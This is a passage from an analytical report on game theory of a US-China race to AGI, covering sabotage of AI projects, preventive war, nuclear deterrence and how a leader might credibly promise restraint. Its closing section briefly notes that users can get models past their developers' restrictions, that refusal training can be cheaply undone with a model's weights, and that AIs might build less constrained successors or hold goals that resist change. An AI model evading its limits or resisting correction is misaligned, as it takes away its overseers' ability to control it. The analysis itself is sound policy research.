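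The countries also play the game over many rounds. AGI arrives in each round with some fixed probability, and until then the countries earn returns from ordinary AI progress. Suppose accelerating alone brings a net gain of 1.4. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in any round, joint restraint is stable as long as it brings each country about 0.16 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50 percent, restraint has to bring 1.4 more per round. An arrangement that holds while AGI looks distant could therefore fail as AGI gets closer. Each country can also threaten to accelerate permanently if the other cheats, but this works only if it can detect cheating, and the threat doesn't deter a country that expects to reach AGI first by cheating, because the game would then be over.

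Root (2026), another RAND author, is more pessimistic about repeated play. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which cooperation brings the highest economic growth but mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium. Root then adds destabilising "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated rounds, and the possibility of preemptive strikes, each of which makes the competition worse. Cooperation, in the form of support for nonproliferation, becomes possible when he includes existential and systemic risks that accumulate, such as misuse or loss of control. Root disagrees with Abraham and colleagues about whether repeated play helps, but in both analyses escaping the race depends on a danger that both countries recognise.

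### The case that racing defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman think that the premises used to justify racing already imply this danger. In their view, racing avoids a serious risk of great-power war only if the rivals do not grasp the stakes, do not know how far the project has got, or expect to win. Energy use, supply chains and the movements of researchers would probably reveal a large project. If the rivals expect to win, the race must be so close that almost everything goes into speed, leaving none of the safety margin that was supposed to justify racing.

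Tight security does not solve the problem. It can stop rivals from stealing the leader's work and keeping pace, but rivals who cannot steal the work have more reason to use force. Concentrating the project in a few secure sites also makes it easier to destroy in a single attack.

A country that avoided war would still have to control the AI it built. A decisive system would need to beat every other military and every other advanced AI of its time, so its abilities would probably have to grow extremely fast. That would leave very little time to develop methods of control. The few people in charge of a system that could defeat any foreign army could also use it against their own government. Katzke and Futerman conclude that both countries would prefer joint restraint even to winning the race.

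In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a country should race only if it thinks the chance that its rival will race is greater than eight-ninths. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*, add that the worse states expect a race to be, the more they can tolerate unreliable verification.

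Another of their examples shows how easily this can fail. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it doesn't. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so it will build the system. If it put the chance of a Chinese project at 5 percent, it would hold back, even though the technology is the same.

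Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question the prize as well. People who favour racing tend to imagine a threshold that gives whoever crosses it first power over everyone else. It may be that only a wide gap does this. An AI at capability level 30 might dominate rivals at level 15 but not those just behind it. (The levels are a device for the argument, and nobody knows how many months of work would separate them.)

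A leader would have trouble opening such a gap. Extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, so catching up is easier than pushing ahead. A follower can also train its models on the leader's outputs or steal the leader's model weights. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reported in 2025 that AI companies were generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level cybersecurity scale, where level five can stop the best-resourced states. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that an intelligence explosion might produce a large gap quickly. But progress at that speed would also make humans more likely to lose control of AI, in which case no country would have the advantage.

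They use payoffs to rank the outcomes. In the initial prisoner's dilemma, each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. The dangers of a race reduce the payoff for joint racing to 1, and doubts about the prize reduce the payoff for racing alone to 3. They say that racing is then no longer dominant. But racing still gives a country the same payoff as restraint if its rival holds back, and a higher one if its rival races, so a country with the slightest doubt that its rival will hold back would race.

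Their case therefore also depends on the claim that a country can influence what its rival does. If racing causes the rival to race too, the choice is between a payoff of 3 for joint restraint and 1 for joint racing. Such influence is plausible if the rival has not yet committed itself, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that no true race to AGI was under way. Their argument gives a government much less reason for restraint if it believes its rival will race regardless, and they take no position on what such a government should do.

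### How much the stakes matter

A numerical example in the style of the RAND game shows how these disagreements affect the result. The winner gets a payoff of 10 and the loser gets 2. A country that accelerates alone wins 80 percent of the time. If both or neither accelerate, each has an even chance of winning. If the winner accelerated, both countries suffer an expected harm C, which combines the chance that things go wrong with how bad the damage would be. These numbers are assumptions, not estimates for AI.

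The rule about harm also differs from the one that Abraham and colleagues use. They make both countries pay if either accelerates. Here, a careful winner spares everyone the harm even if the loser was reckless. The payoffs to one country are:

| | Rival holds back | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **It holds back** | 6 | 3.6 − 0.8C |
| **It accelerates** | 8.4 − 0.8C | 6 − C |

If its rival holds back, a country does better by accelerating only when C is below 3. If its rival accelerates, that threshold rises to 12. Accelerating is therefore the dominant strategy when C is below 3, and holding back is dominant when C is above 12. Between 3 and 12, the countries face a trust dilemma, in which each does best by matching the other. Under the original RAND rule, the same prizes give a single threshold at 2.4, with a prisoner's dilemma below it and a trust dilemma above it.

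Suppose the leader is bidding for a monopoly and the loser expects to be at its mercy, so that losing is worth −10 instead of 2. This goes beyond the RAND model, in which even the loser gains something from AGI. Racing is now dominant for any harm up to 7.5, and restraint is dominant only above 30. At a harm of 5, where the choice to race used to depend on whether each country trusted the other, both will now race whatever they believe about each other.

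The change is also large where the trust dilemma remains. With a harm of 10 and the original prizes, a country should race only if it thinks its rival is more than 93 percent likely to accelerate. When losing is worth −10, that threshold falls to 33 percent. The danger of the technology and the value of winning are unchanged, but each country now needs far more confidence that its rival will hold back before it does so itself.

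In this example, the best choice depends on the size of the harm relative to the gap between winning and losing. Racing is dominant if the harm is less than 0.375 times the gap, and restraint is dominant if it is more than 1.5 times the gap. The danger of superintelligence is not enough to show that countries will hold back, because the power that makes it dangerous also widens the gap. Katzke and Futerman's argument requires the expected harm to grow at least as fast as the gap. They have a reason to think it would, since losing control of a system that could defeat a superpower would be terrible. But a government that trusts its engineers will put the probability of losing control close to zero, so its estimate of the expected harm will stay small however powerful the system is.

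The leader can also narrow the gap between winning and losing by sharing. If the loser could count on getting 6, the thresholds would fall to a harm of 1.5, below which racing is dominant, and 6, above which restraint is dominant. The thresholds would also fall if speed gave less of an advantage. With the original prizes, they would be about 1.3 and 2 if a lone accelerator won only 60 percent of the time.

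### When a laggard gives up

Both countries start level in the RAND game. An advocate of a monopoly bid could object that a rival far behind will not race at all, because it will see that it has almost no chance. Economists call this the discouragement effect. March and Sahm (2016), in *Asymmetric Discouragement in Asymmetric Contests*, use the standard model for it, a lottery in which each side's spending buys tickets and one ticket wins the whole prize. If the leader gets t tickets for every one that the same money buys its rival, and winning instead of losing is worth V to both, then in equilibrium each side spends

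tV ÷ (1 + t)²

The leader and its rival spend the same amount, although the leader is t times as likely to win. They spend the most when they are equally effective. As the leader's advantage grows, each extra unit of spending raises the rival's chances by less, and the leader can spend less without hurting its own chances much.

The gap between winning and losing was 8 in the first version of the race above and 20 in the second. With those stakes, each side spends:

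| Leader's effectiveness relative to the rival's (t) | Stake of 8 | Stake of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal) | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| 9 | 0.7 | 1.8 |

A bigger lead does calm the race if the stake is fixed, as the advocate says, but a monopoly bid also raises the stake. Suppose two sides are level with a stake of 8, and a bid then makes the leader four times as effective as its rival and raises the stake to 20. The rival's spending rises from 2.0 to 3.2, even though it now has only one chance in five of winning. With the stake at 20, the leader has to be almost eight times as effective before the rival spends less than it did at the start. At nine times, the rival spends 1.8. The stakes, the lottery and the values of t, the leader's relative effectiveness, are assumptions, and nobody has measured how much more effective one country's AI spending is than another's.

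In this model the laggard never gives up, but it might if it had to pay a large sum to enter. With a stake of 20 and a leader four times as effective, the laggard's expected winnings exceed its spending by only 0.8. If it first needed data centres that cost 1, it would do better to drop out. A competitor equal to the leader would expect to gain 5 before that cost, so it would stay in. This is probably the best argument for expecting a large lead to end a race, since a frontier AI project needs a lot of expensive equipment before it can compete.

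Drugov and Ryvkin (2020) argue in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests* that the discouragement effect has no robust theoretical foundation, at least in contests where both sides choose their effort once. In one of their examples, the stronger side's advantage multiplies the effect of its own effort and reduces the effect of its opponent's, and luck is then added to the result. As the gap grows, the weaker side tries less hard but the stronger side tries harder, and total effort rises. In another example with added luck, the advantage works like a head start, and both sides try less hard as the gap grows. Drugov and Ryvkin also cite mixed evidence from sport, where the presence of a star made other competitors perform worse in golf and chess but better in sprinting and swimming.

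March and Sahm tested the lottery on 192 people in Munich. In some sessions everyone got one ticket per point spent, and in others one player in each pair got two. The formula predicts that both players in an unequal pair will spend about 11 percent less than players in an equal one. With a prize of 1,000 points, the weaker players actually spent 26.5 percent less, while the stronger ones spent almost as much as players in equal pairs. With practice, however, the weaker players raised their average spending from 155 points in the first three rounds with this prize to 230 in the last three.

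Other experiments suggest the opposite. In *Inequality and Competitive Effort*, Fallucchi, Ramalingam and colleagues found that players with weaker abilities reacted very aggressively in contests of the same kind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who were behind in a simulated AI race were more likely to choose unsafe development.

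A rival that stops racing may also have turned to sabotage as a better use of its resources. In the lottery with a stake of 20 and a leader nine times as effective, the laggard can expect to gain only 0.2 after its spending. If it could damage the leader's project enough to make the two sides equal, it could expect to gain 5. The worse the laggard's chances in the race, the more it stands to gain from sabotage compared with further spending.

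## Would rivals sabotage or attack an exclusive AI project?

A rival that has fallen behind may gain more from sabotage than from continuing to race, but only if it can reach the leader's project, do lasting damage and survive the response. Since early 2025, a small group of security researchers, most of them in the United States, has debated whether a government could do this in practice and whether it would try. Their conclusions are informed judgements based on nuclear history, deterrence theory and how the AI industry works now. Their answers depend heavily on whether they mean covert sabotage, which the attacker hopes to hide or deny, or an open military attack.

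### The argument for expecting sabotage

The idea of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates its reasoning and answers its critics. A state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could develop and field new weapons faster than others could respond, and might even find a way around nuclear deterrence. Rivals could not rely on its promises, and they would be in danger if it lost control of its own system. In the bargaining example, a rival had less reason to fight if it thought the leader's project would probably fail. But if failure can mean an uncontrolled superintelligence, doubts about the leader's competence do not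 reassure rivals, and even the leader's allies have cause for alarm.

Hendrycks and Khoja worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human researchers. This could turn a lead of a few months into dominance. They think powerful states could disrupt such a project because it needs hardware worth billions of dollars, in data centres too large and hot to hide easily underground. Security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A leader could fix these weaknesses only by diverting time and money from getting ahead.

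A rival could start with steps short of a military attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a ladder of responses that runs from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks and physical attacks on AI facilities to wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who is a critic of the thesis, summarises the ladder this way in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). Starting low gives the leader a chance to back down and shows the rival whether a milder step is enough.

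Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to make this threat more orderly. States would explain their escalation ladders in advance, discuss which projects they would not tolerate, build data centres far from cities, and let other states adequately monitor what happens inside them. They would also avoid protecting their projects so heavily that others saw it as a bid for dominance. MAIM is named after mutual assured destruction, but nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, whereas a state following MAIM would disable a project before its owner could finish it. Hendrycks and Khoja liken this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They hope the arrangement would hold for some years, until states could agree on something more stable.

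*Superintelligence Strategy* both predicts that states will behave this way and advises them to. The prediction matters more for the transition problem because, if it is right, a monopoly bid would provoke sabotage whether or not anyone follows the advice.

### Where the critics disagree

One difficulty for a rival is deciding when to act. Wildeford and Delaney observed in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (April 2025) that AI improves in small steps, unlike a nuclear launch, which is a single, unmistakable event. A leader can therefore keep advancing without ever giving its rival a clear reason to strike. MIRI adds that a threshold at fully automated research would be nearly as late as possible. A model that gets better at ordinary programming also gets better at AI research, so a rival would have to draw the line around much of the industry or wait until it had very little time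 to react. Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at advanced chip production or the concentration of computing power in data centres.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give an intelligence recursion months or years to produce superintelligence, and that a threat does not need a precise threshold. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. But a government that sabotages a power grid knows it is committing a hostile act, whereas one that lets its companies train a better model may think it is doing nothing unusual. The rival may therefore have to enforce its limits to make them known. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this, and say that early, limited attacks can show the leader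 that it has gone too far. They also say that MAIM works even if the victim cannot tell who attacked it. But a leader that mistakes sabotage for a technical fault, or blames the wrong country, will not learn whose limit it crossed.

Critics also doubt that sabotage would do enough. MIRI notes that if someone interferes with a training run, its developers can usually go back to an earlier version. The essay cites Stuxnet, a computer worm that succeeded in damaging Iranian centrifuges for enriching uranium but probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. As for open attack, Michael Mazarr of RAND argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026) that neither the United States nor China can hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He was returning to objections that he, Karl Mueller and Iskander Rehman, also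 of RAND, raised in a March 2025 reply to *Superintelligence Strategy*. The three also argued, in a passage Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that a leader threatened with sabotage might as well carry on and hope to escape it, because giving up a project is about as bad as losing it to sabotage.

A delay may still be enough to prevent a monopoly, because the rival only has to slow the leader's project for as long as it needs to catch up. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in early 2025. Sabotage that delayed American developers by six months would have closed that gap, if Chinese developers had kept working at the same pace. In a comment under their essay, a defender of MAIM counted the theft of model weights as maiming too, since it also narrows the gap. But the rival might have to succeed several times, and during a recursion it would have to cause each delay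 quickly, before the leader's systems improved beyond reach.

The third dispute is over whether rivals would dare to act. Training a model is now normal and legal, whereas firing missiles at a data centre is far outside what governments accept. Even a cyberattack carries some nuclear risk. Wildeford and Delaney point to the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear posture review, which declared that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might prefer to risk American domination than to risk nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change once governments understand the stakes, and they compare this to mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. They see the state seeking total dominance as the aggressor and sabotage as self-defence.

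The RAND critics fear that governments might be too willing to sabotage or attack a rival's project. If each side watched the other for a moment of danger that neither could identify, the result could be what Mazarr and his colleagues called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is a fair defence of their proposals, but it also implies that a monopoly bid would be dangerous. They also suggest that a state with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

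### Putting numbers on the forecast

Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, tried to say how likely all this is. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the forecast into three steps and gives his own confidence in each. He thinks it about 70 percent likely that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If it does, he puts the chance that China will delay American AI by at least six months, through anything from cyberattacks to military strikes, at about 60 percent. If that happens, he thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these figures gives the 25 percent or so that he reports for the whole forecast. They also imply probabilities for the other outcomes:

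| Outcome implied by Delaney's figures | Probability |
|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose its power | 30% |
| China expects it, but does not delay American AI by six months | 28% |
| China causes the delay, and the United States does not back down | 17% |
| China causes the delay, and the United States backs down | 25% |

On these figures, serious interference is more likely than not to end in restraint, but there is about a one in six chance that the United States continues anyway. That could mean a war, or a race that continues in better-protected data centres. The figures are one researcher's estimates, and he did not derive them from past cases. He expects severe attacks to be much less likely than mild ones, so most of the 42 percent for serious interference presumably comes from its milder forms. The second row covers both doing nothing and minor sabotage that delays the leader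 by a few weeks.

### Why preventive war looks unlikely

The most cautious assessment comes from RAND. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set aside the question of whether the technology will arrive and consider the political consequences if it does. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes the four variables in their framework:

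- the kind of power shift that a government expects, including its size and speed
- how well different preventive strategies would work
- what those strategies would cost
- whether the government thinks conflict with its rival is inevitable, either as a war or as excessive demands once the rival is stronger.

These are close to the quantities in the bargaining example, but that example had only one form of attack, with fixed losses for the attacker. A real government can choose among several. It might judge that an open attack would be effective but ruinous for itself, while covert sabotage would do it little harm but be only moderately useful. The pressure to attack is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, and expect whoever develops it first to stay ahead. The pressure falls if AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, because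 a government that is behind then has time to catch up.

Burdette and Demelash apply the framework to three scenarios in which such pressure could lead to war. They conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms. Leaders might choose it only if they believed that the shift would be decisive and irreversible, that their enemies would use it to destroy them, and that force would stop it without starting a general war that destroyed them anyway.

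This conclusion conflicts with MAIM less than it seems to, because Burdette and Demelash estimate the likelihood of war, whereas much of what Hendrycks and his co-authors predict would fall short of war. A rival could interfere covertly for years without either side starting a war, though the interference could also lead to one by accident if the leader misjudged what had happened or decided to retaliate.

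### An attack to keep a monopoly

Burdette and Demelash also judge that preventive war is relatively more likely to come from an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than from an attempt to prevent one. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion. This is a bigger problem for advocates of a monopoly than the other main finding.

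The bargaining example helps explain why, because the leader in it would accept a cost of war twice as high as the one that deterred its rival. A power that already has AGI would also know from its own working system what the technology can do, and so what it stood to lose if others built one too, whereas its rivals would have had to act on a forecast about an unfinished project.

The finding weakens the claim that a monopoly would bring peace, because other states would probably keep trying to build AGI themselves. Aschenbrenner's plan relies on a nonproliferation regime, which somebody would have to enforce against any country that refused his deal. Whenever a rival came close to AGI, the leader would have to choose between sharing its position and using force. Covert sabotage might be enough, as it was for a time when the United States and Israel used it against Iran's centrifuges, but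 a large and determined rival could rebuild. The peace would then last only as long as the leader was willing and able to keep attacking. A rival that foresaw this would also have more reason to act before the leader completed its project.

Both kinds of war may be improbable, even if one is more likely than the other. A monopolist might also be so far ahead that nobody would try to catch up. But a successful bid for monopoly would still leave a danger of preventive attack, and the leader would have the strongest motive to launch one.

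### Whether AI could disarm a nuclear power

All these arguments are weaker if superintelligence would not be decisive. Fearon, whose bargaining model explains why a declining state might attack, makes the most detailed case for that view. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, he argues that AGI and superintelligence probably would not end the protection nuclear weapons give.

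To overcome nuclear deterrence, AI would have to enable either a first strike that destroyed all of an enemy's nuclear forces or a nearly perfect defence against those that survived. A first strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at about the same time. This would require thousands of uncertain steps by machines and people, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation under real conditions. Better analysis would help the attacker find targets, but the defender could use decoys and choose locations by a physical random process, such as a coin toss, that no outsider could predict, however intelligent.

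A simple calculation shows how hard this is. Suppose an attacker must destroy 200 targets and has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently. The chance of destroying them all is only 13 percent, and on average two survive. Even at 99.9 percent per target, the attacker would have almost one chance in five of leaving a weapon that could be fired back. These numbers are illustrative, and failures in a real attack would probably not be independent. Fearon stresses that the attacker could not know its true odds, because it would have no comparable attacks to estimate them from.

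A cyberattack on the systems that control nuclear weapons might reduce the number of explosions needed. But states already keep much of this equipment disconnected from outside networks, and could disconnect more of it. The effects of an attack on communications would also be temporary, so the attacker would have to quickly use physical force or overthrow the government.

Fearon thinks perfect defence is even harder. An enemy can use missiles that change course unpredictably, smuggle a weapon into the country, or leave one on the seabed. Russia's work on Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, seems to stem partly from worries about American missile defence.

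If nuclear forces survive, Fearon thinks that even enormous economic growth would give the leader only limited power over another nuclear state. North Korea's population is less than half of South Korea's and about 7 percent of the United States', but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. American superiority has not forced it to give up its weapons programme. Before nuclear weapons, Fearon writes, a serious conflict between major powers was like a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. Between nuclear powers it is more like an auction in which states bid by running risks of nuclear war, and a weaker state can win if it cares more about the outcome.

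If this analysis is right, a rival has much less reason to attack a monopoly bid, because it could survive losing the race, but the leader also has much less reason to make one. If superior power cannot make North Korea stop building nuclear weapons, an AI monopoly could hardly make China stop building AI, and the competition would continue.

Fearon still sees some dangers. A one-sided advantage in cyberwarfare could greatly strengthen a conventional attack, at least for a while, and AI might help a state seize territory that isn't vital to a nuclear-armed opponent. A state that thought its nuclear forces were becoming less secure would also build new ones, and that arms race would have its own risks. His argument is strongest for a country that has time to adjust. If AI improved far faster than anyone could build submarines or move warheads, the rival might be vulnerable for a time, even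 if countermeasures existed in principle. Fearon acknowledges that politics and organisation would determine how quickly a threatened state responded.

### What governments believe

Like Van Evera, Karl Mueller, a RAND critic of MAIM, stresses that governments act on what they believe, whether or not it is true. His chapter follows Fearon's in Kreps and colleagues' volume, whose editors contrast the two: even if a disarming first strike is a fantasy, a government that fears one may act to prevent it.

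In Mueller's account, war requires both a motive and a failure of deterrence, in which leaders decide that force is a good idea despite its risks. Open attacks are easier to deter than covert ones. The American and Chinese nuclear arsenals do a lot to discourage large strikes on either country, and no state could bomb American data centres anonymously. Covert sabotage is harder to deter with threats of punishment, because the attacker may expect to escape blame. It can also require so few resources that a low chance of success is no obstacle, although attacks small enough to conceal will often do less damage. Threats to retaliate in kind may not deter a rival that is losing, because it would gladly let both sides' AI programmes suffer if its own was worth less.

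Mueller also gives an ordinary reason for China to leave American projects alone. Its leaders may want to follow fast. They could let American companies pay for the discoveries, copy the results, and count on Chinese industry to put them to better use. An attack would then destroy work that China hoped to exploit, whereas espionage would be a priority. Chinese leaders might also doubt that the American government could control an AGI built by a private laboratory. This strategy depends on continued access, however, which an exclusive project is designed to cut off. (Many of the more alarming forecasts assume that the rival cannot copy, and many of the more relaxed ones assume that it can.)

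Because beliefs matter, people who advise governments face a dilemma. Clark notes that policymakers who fully accept how powerful AGI could be also have the strongest motive for preventive attack. Convincing them may make them more careful about safety, but it may equally make them more afraid of each other. On this reasoning, a leader that tells its public that whoever wins AI will dominate the world gives its rivals a reason to stop it.

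So far, neither government seems to have drawn that conclusion. Mazarr reported in 2026 that American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay there. He also reported that most accounts of official Chinese thinking described a gradual competition in which using AI widely mattered as much as having the best model. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, so no single moment would give one side total superiority. If he is right, the power shift would resemble the slow decline in the bargaining example, which the two sides could manage without fighting. He concedes that a single, profound threshold could change this.

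Sarah Kreps, writing in the same volume as Fearon and Mueller, thinks the uncertain period before AGI is more dangerous than AGI itself. She concludes that a faster and more transparent race could be safer because it would shorten that period. Another contributor, the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, objects that speed makes companies and countries neglect safety. A fast bid could also shift power suddenly, which in Powell's model is more likely to lead to war than a series of small shifts.

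### Does protection prevent an attack or provoke one?

The recommendations conflict most directly on whether to protect data centres. Burdette and Demelash favour dispersed, hardened sites with spare capacity, so that no single attack could stop progress. Mazarr recommends similar measures, together with mutual promises not to attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should make its AI industry more resilient whatever course the race takes. MAIM's defenders would rather keep projects vulnerable, because a rival that can still stop the leader easily has no need to panic.

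Each recommendation makes sense against a different kind of opponent. Protection deters a rival that would commit sabotage if it were easy but would never start a war. It may be counterproductive against a rival that believes its survival is at stake, because closing off covert sabotage leaves that rival only open attack or submission. Building the defences also shows the rival that its chance to act is disappearing. The risk of attack is greatest during this period, since the rival can still attack but expects to lose that option soon. To choose between the recommendations, the leader would need to know which kind of rival it faces, and it would probably have to guess.

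### How the arguments balance

Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, treat preventive war as a serious possibility but do not predict it. They give several reasons to doubt it would happen. Policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. A rival might not be able to eliminate the leader's programme, and it is unclear whether cyberattacks would succeed. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over what looks like harmless activity on the other's territory.

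On the other side, they cite the Cuban missile crisis, in which the United States risked nuclear war rather than accept a change in the balance of power. They think a government would be most likely to take such a risk if it saw a rival's leading systems already improving themselves in an intelligence explosion. The disbelief that protects against war today might then disappear within weeks. They are also not satisfied with Fearon's doubt that anyone can usefully define a superintelligence, since people before modern medicine found viruses hard to conceive of, and that did not make viruses improbable.

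Rendall and colleagues also describe how covert operations could lead to an open war that neither side intended. A state might secretly compromise its rival's systems, and the rival, unaware of this, might enter a crisis overconfident. Both could then expect to win. The most likely place for such a crisis is Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and whose status China and the United States already dispute. An AI race would make a confrontation there more likely to turn into war. Delaney notes that attacks on AI facilities in the United States would seem much less outlandish once fighting had begun.

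## Whether a leader can promise restraint

A rival's decision to attack depends on what it expects the leader to do with its advantage, so the leader could try to change that expectation. In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller sorts the ways of averting attacks on AI projects into denial (making attacks fail), punishment (threatening to retaliate) and positive inducements (making peace more attractive than attacking). Patell and Guest ask how far the United States could reassure its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival, even if it had AI that made doing so easy. They call such a threat "trampling", and a policy of renouncing it "restraint".

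A leader that kept a promise not to threaten its rivals' survival could still dictate terms on Taiwan or trade, so rivals would have other reasons to fear it. But a government would be most likely to risk nuclear war if its survival were threatened.

A leader's promise of restraint will do little to reassure rivals on its own, because a leader that planned to dominate them would make the same promise. Ronald Reagan's offer to share missile defences with the Soviet Union met with this kind of doubt. American statements about AI may not reassure rivals either. *AI and Grand Strategy*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, notes that the second Trump administration's National Security Strategy declares that AI "will decide the future of military power".

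### Four ways to pay for a promise

A leader's promise is easier to believe if the leader loses something by making or breaking it. Patell and Guest use political scientist Kai Quek's list of four costly signals, which differ in when the leader bears the loss and whether its later conduct affects the size of that loss.

| Signal | When the leader pays | Example for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks the promise | A public vow to use AI only in ways that respect other countries' sovereignty |
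| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Research on making AI models obey a rule against violating sovereignty |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Paying for that research every year |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping the promise | Money or AI chips left with a third party, which keeps them if the leader attacks |

Sunk and installment costs cannot show a rival that the leader will keep its promise. In the bargaining example, the leader would get 6 if it promised the rival a permanent share and kept its word, compared with 3 from a war. Once dominant, it could break the promise and take all 10. Ignoring the delay before it could do so, an honest leader would pay up to 3 to avoid the war, while a leader that planned to cheat would pay up to 7. A cheat would make any payment an honest leader would, so the rival learns nothing from it. Patell and Guest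 prove the same result in a general model. Mobilising troops in a crisis can show resolve because a state that cared little about the dispute would not bother. Promising restraint is different because an aggressive state gains more from being believed than an honest one does.

Tying hands and reducible costs can work because they change what the leader will want to do later. In the example, cheating would gain the leader 4, so the penalty for cheating must be at least 4. Even an aggressive leader would then keep its promise, so the rival would not need to know which kind of leader it faced.

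It is hard to see where a large enough penalty would come from. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained from it. Other governments usually punish cheats by refusing to cooperate with them in future, but a dominant state may no longer need their cooperation. Patell and Guest think such a state would still have some reason to keep its promise, since it might not want to rule as a tyrant when it could prosper without doing so, but they doubt this would be enough.

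Patell and Guest also discuss an escrow mechanism, in which the leader leaves a deposit with a third party. This does not depend on anyone's disapproval, but if the leader gets the deposit back on a fixed date, it can wait until then to attack. They therefore suggest housing many American AI chips indefinitely in a country over which the United States has little control. American users could run the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. The United States might try to take the chips back by force, but it would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time. It would also have to trust the host not to let the rival use the chips.

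### Why a promise might not last

One general obstacle is what Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. A penalty that matters to the United States today might matter little if it gained a decisive strategic advantage. If AI made the prize in the example ten times larger, cheating would gain the leader 40, and a deposit worth 5 would no longer deter it. To address this, the deposit could grow with the American economy. Patell and Guest also suggest, speculatively, depositing things that AI could not make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts.

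The type shift problem is that a government's intentions may change after it promises restraint. An election can replace a restrained government with an aggressive one, and officials who made the promise sincerely may change their minds when domination becomes possible. In Patell and Guest's model, a rival attacks despite the promise if the chance of such a change exceeds the harm from war divided by the harm from being trampled. If being trampled were five times as bad as a war, a chance above 20 percent would be enough. But this calculation assumes that an aggressive government would break the promise. A penalty large enough to stop even the most aggressive government would still work after an election, so making the penalty large enough is probably the more basic difficulty.

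Some ordinary policies could make a leader's retreat from a promise of restraint slower or more visible. The United States could appoint military leaders with a record of restraint, write respect for sovereignty into the documents that define how AI models should behave, and give Congress more oversight of secret weapons programmes that use AI. It could also require the president to consult Congress before a first strike, though such a law would need careful wording. A 2014 war powers bill, which never passed, defined significant armed conflict as combat by members of the armed forces lasting more than a week. An attack by AI-designed weapons might fall outside that definition, because it might involve no soldiers and end sooner. These policies could also backfire, since new rules for AI weapons might convince a rival that such weapons were coming.

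### Removing the option to attack

Patell and Guest's other approach is a foreclosure guarantee, an action that makes it very difficult or impossible for the leader to trample anyone later. For example, the leader might guarantee that its AI systems lack the abilities needed to trample others, or would refuse to use those abilities even if the government asked. A rival that was certain of the guarantee would not have to worry about the leader's intentions.

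No one can yet provide that certainty. Users often get AI models to do things their developers tried to prevent, and anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse. The rival would also have to be sure that no secret system existed, which might mean tracking large amounts of computing power throughout the United States. Even an AI that refused all military work could make scientific discoveries that people then turned into weapons. It might also help build a successor without the same limits. The leader could try to make each generation of AI pass the limits on to the next, but this would require AIs whose goals resist change, and people may need to change those goals if something goes wrong.

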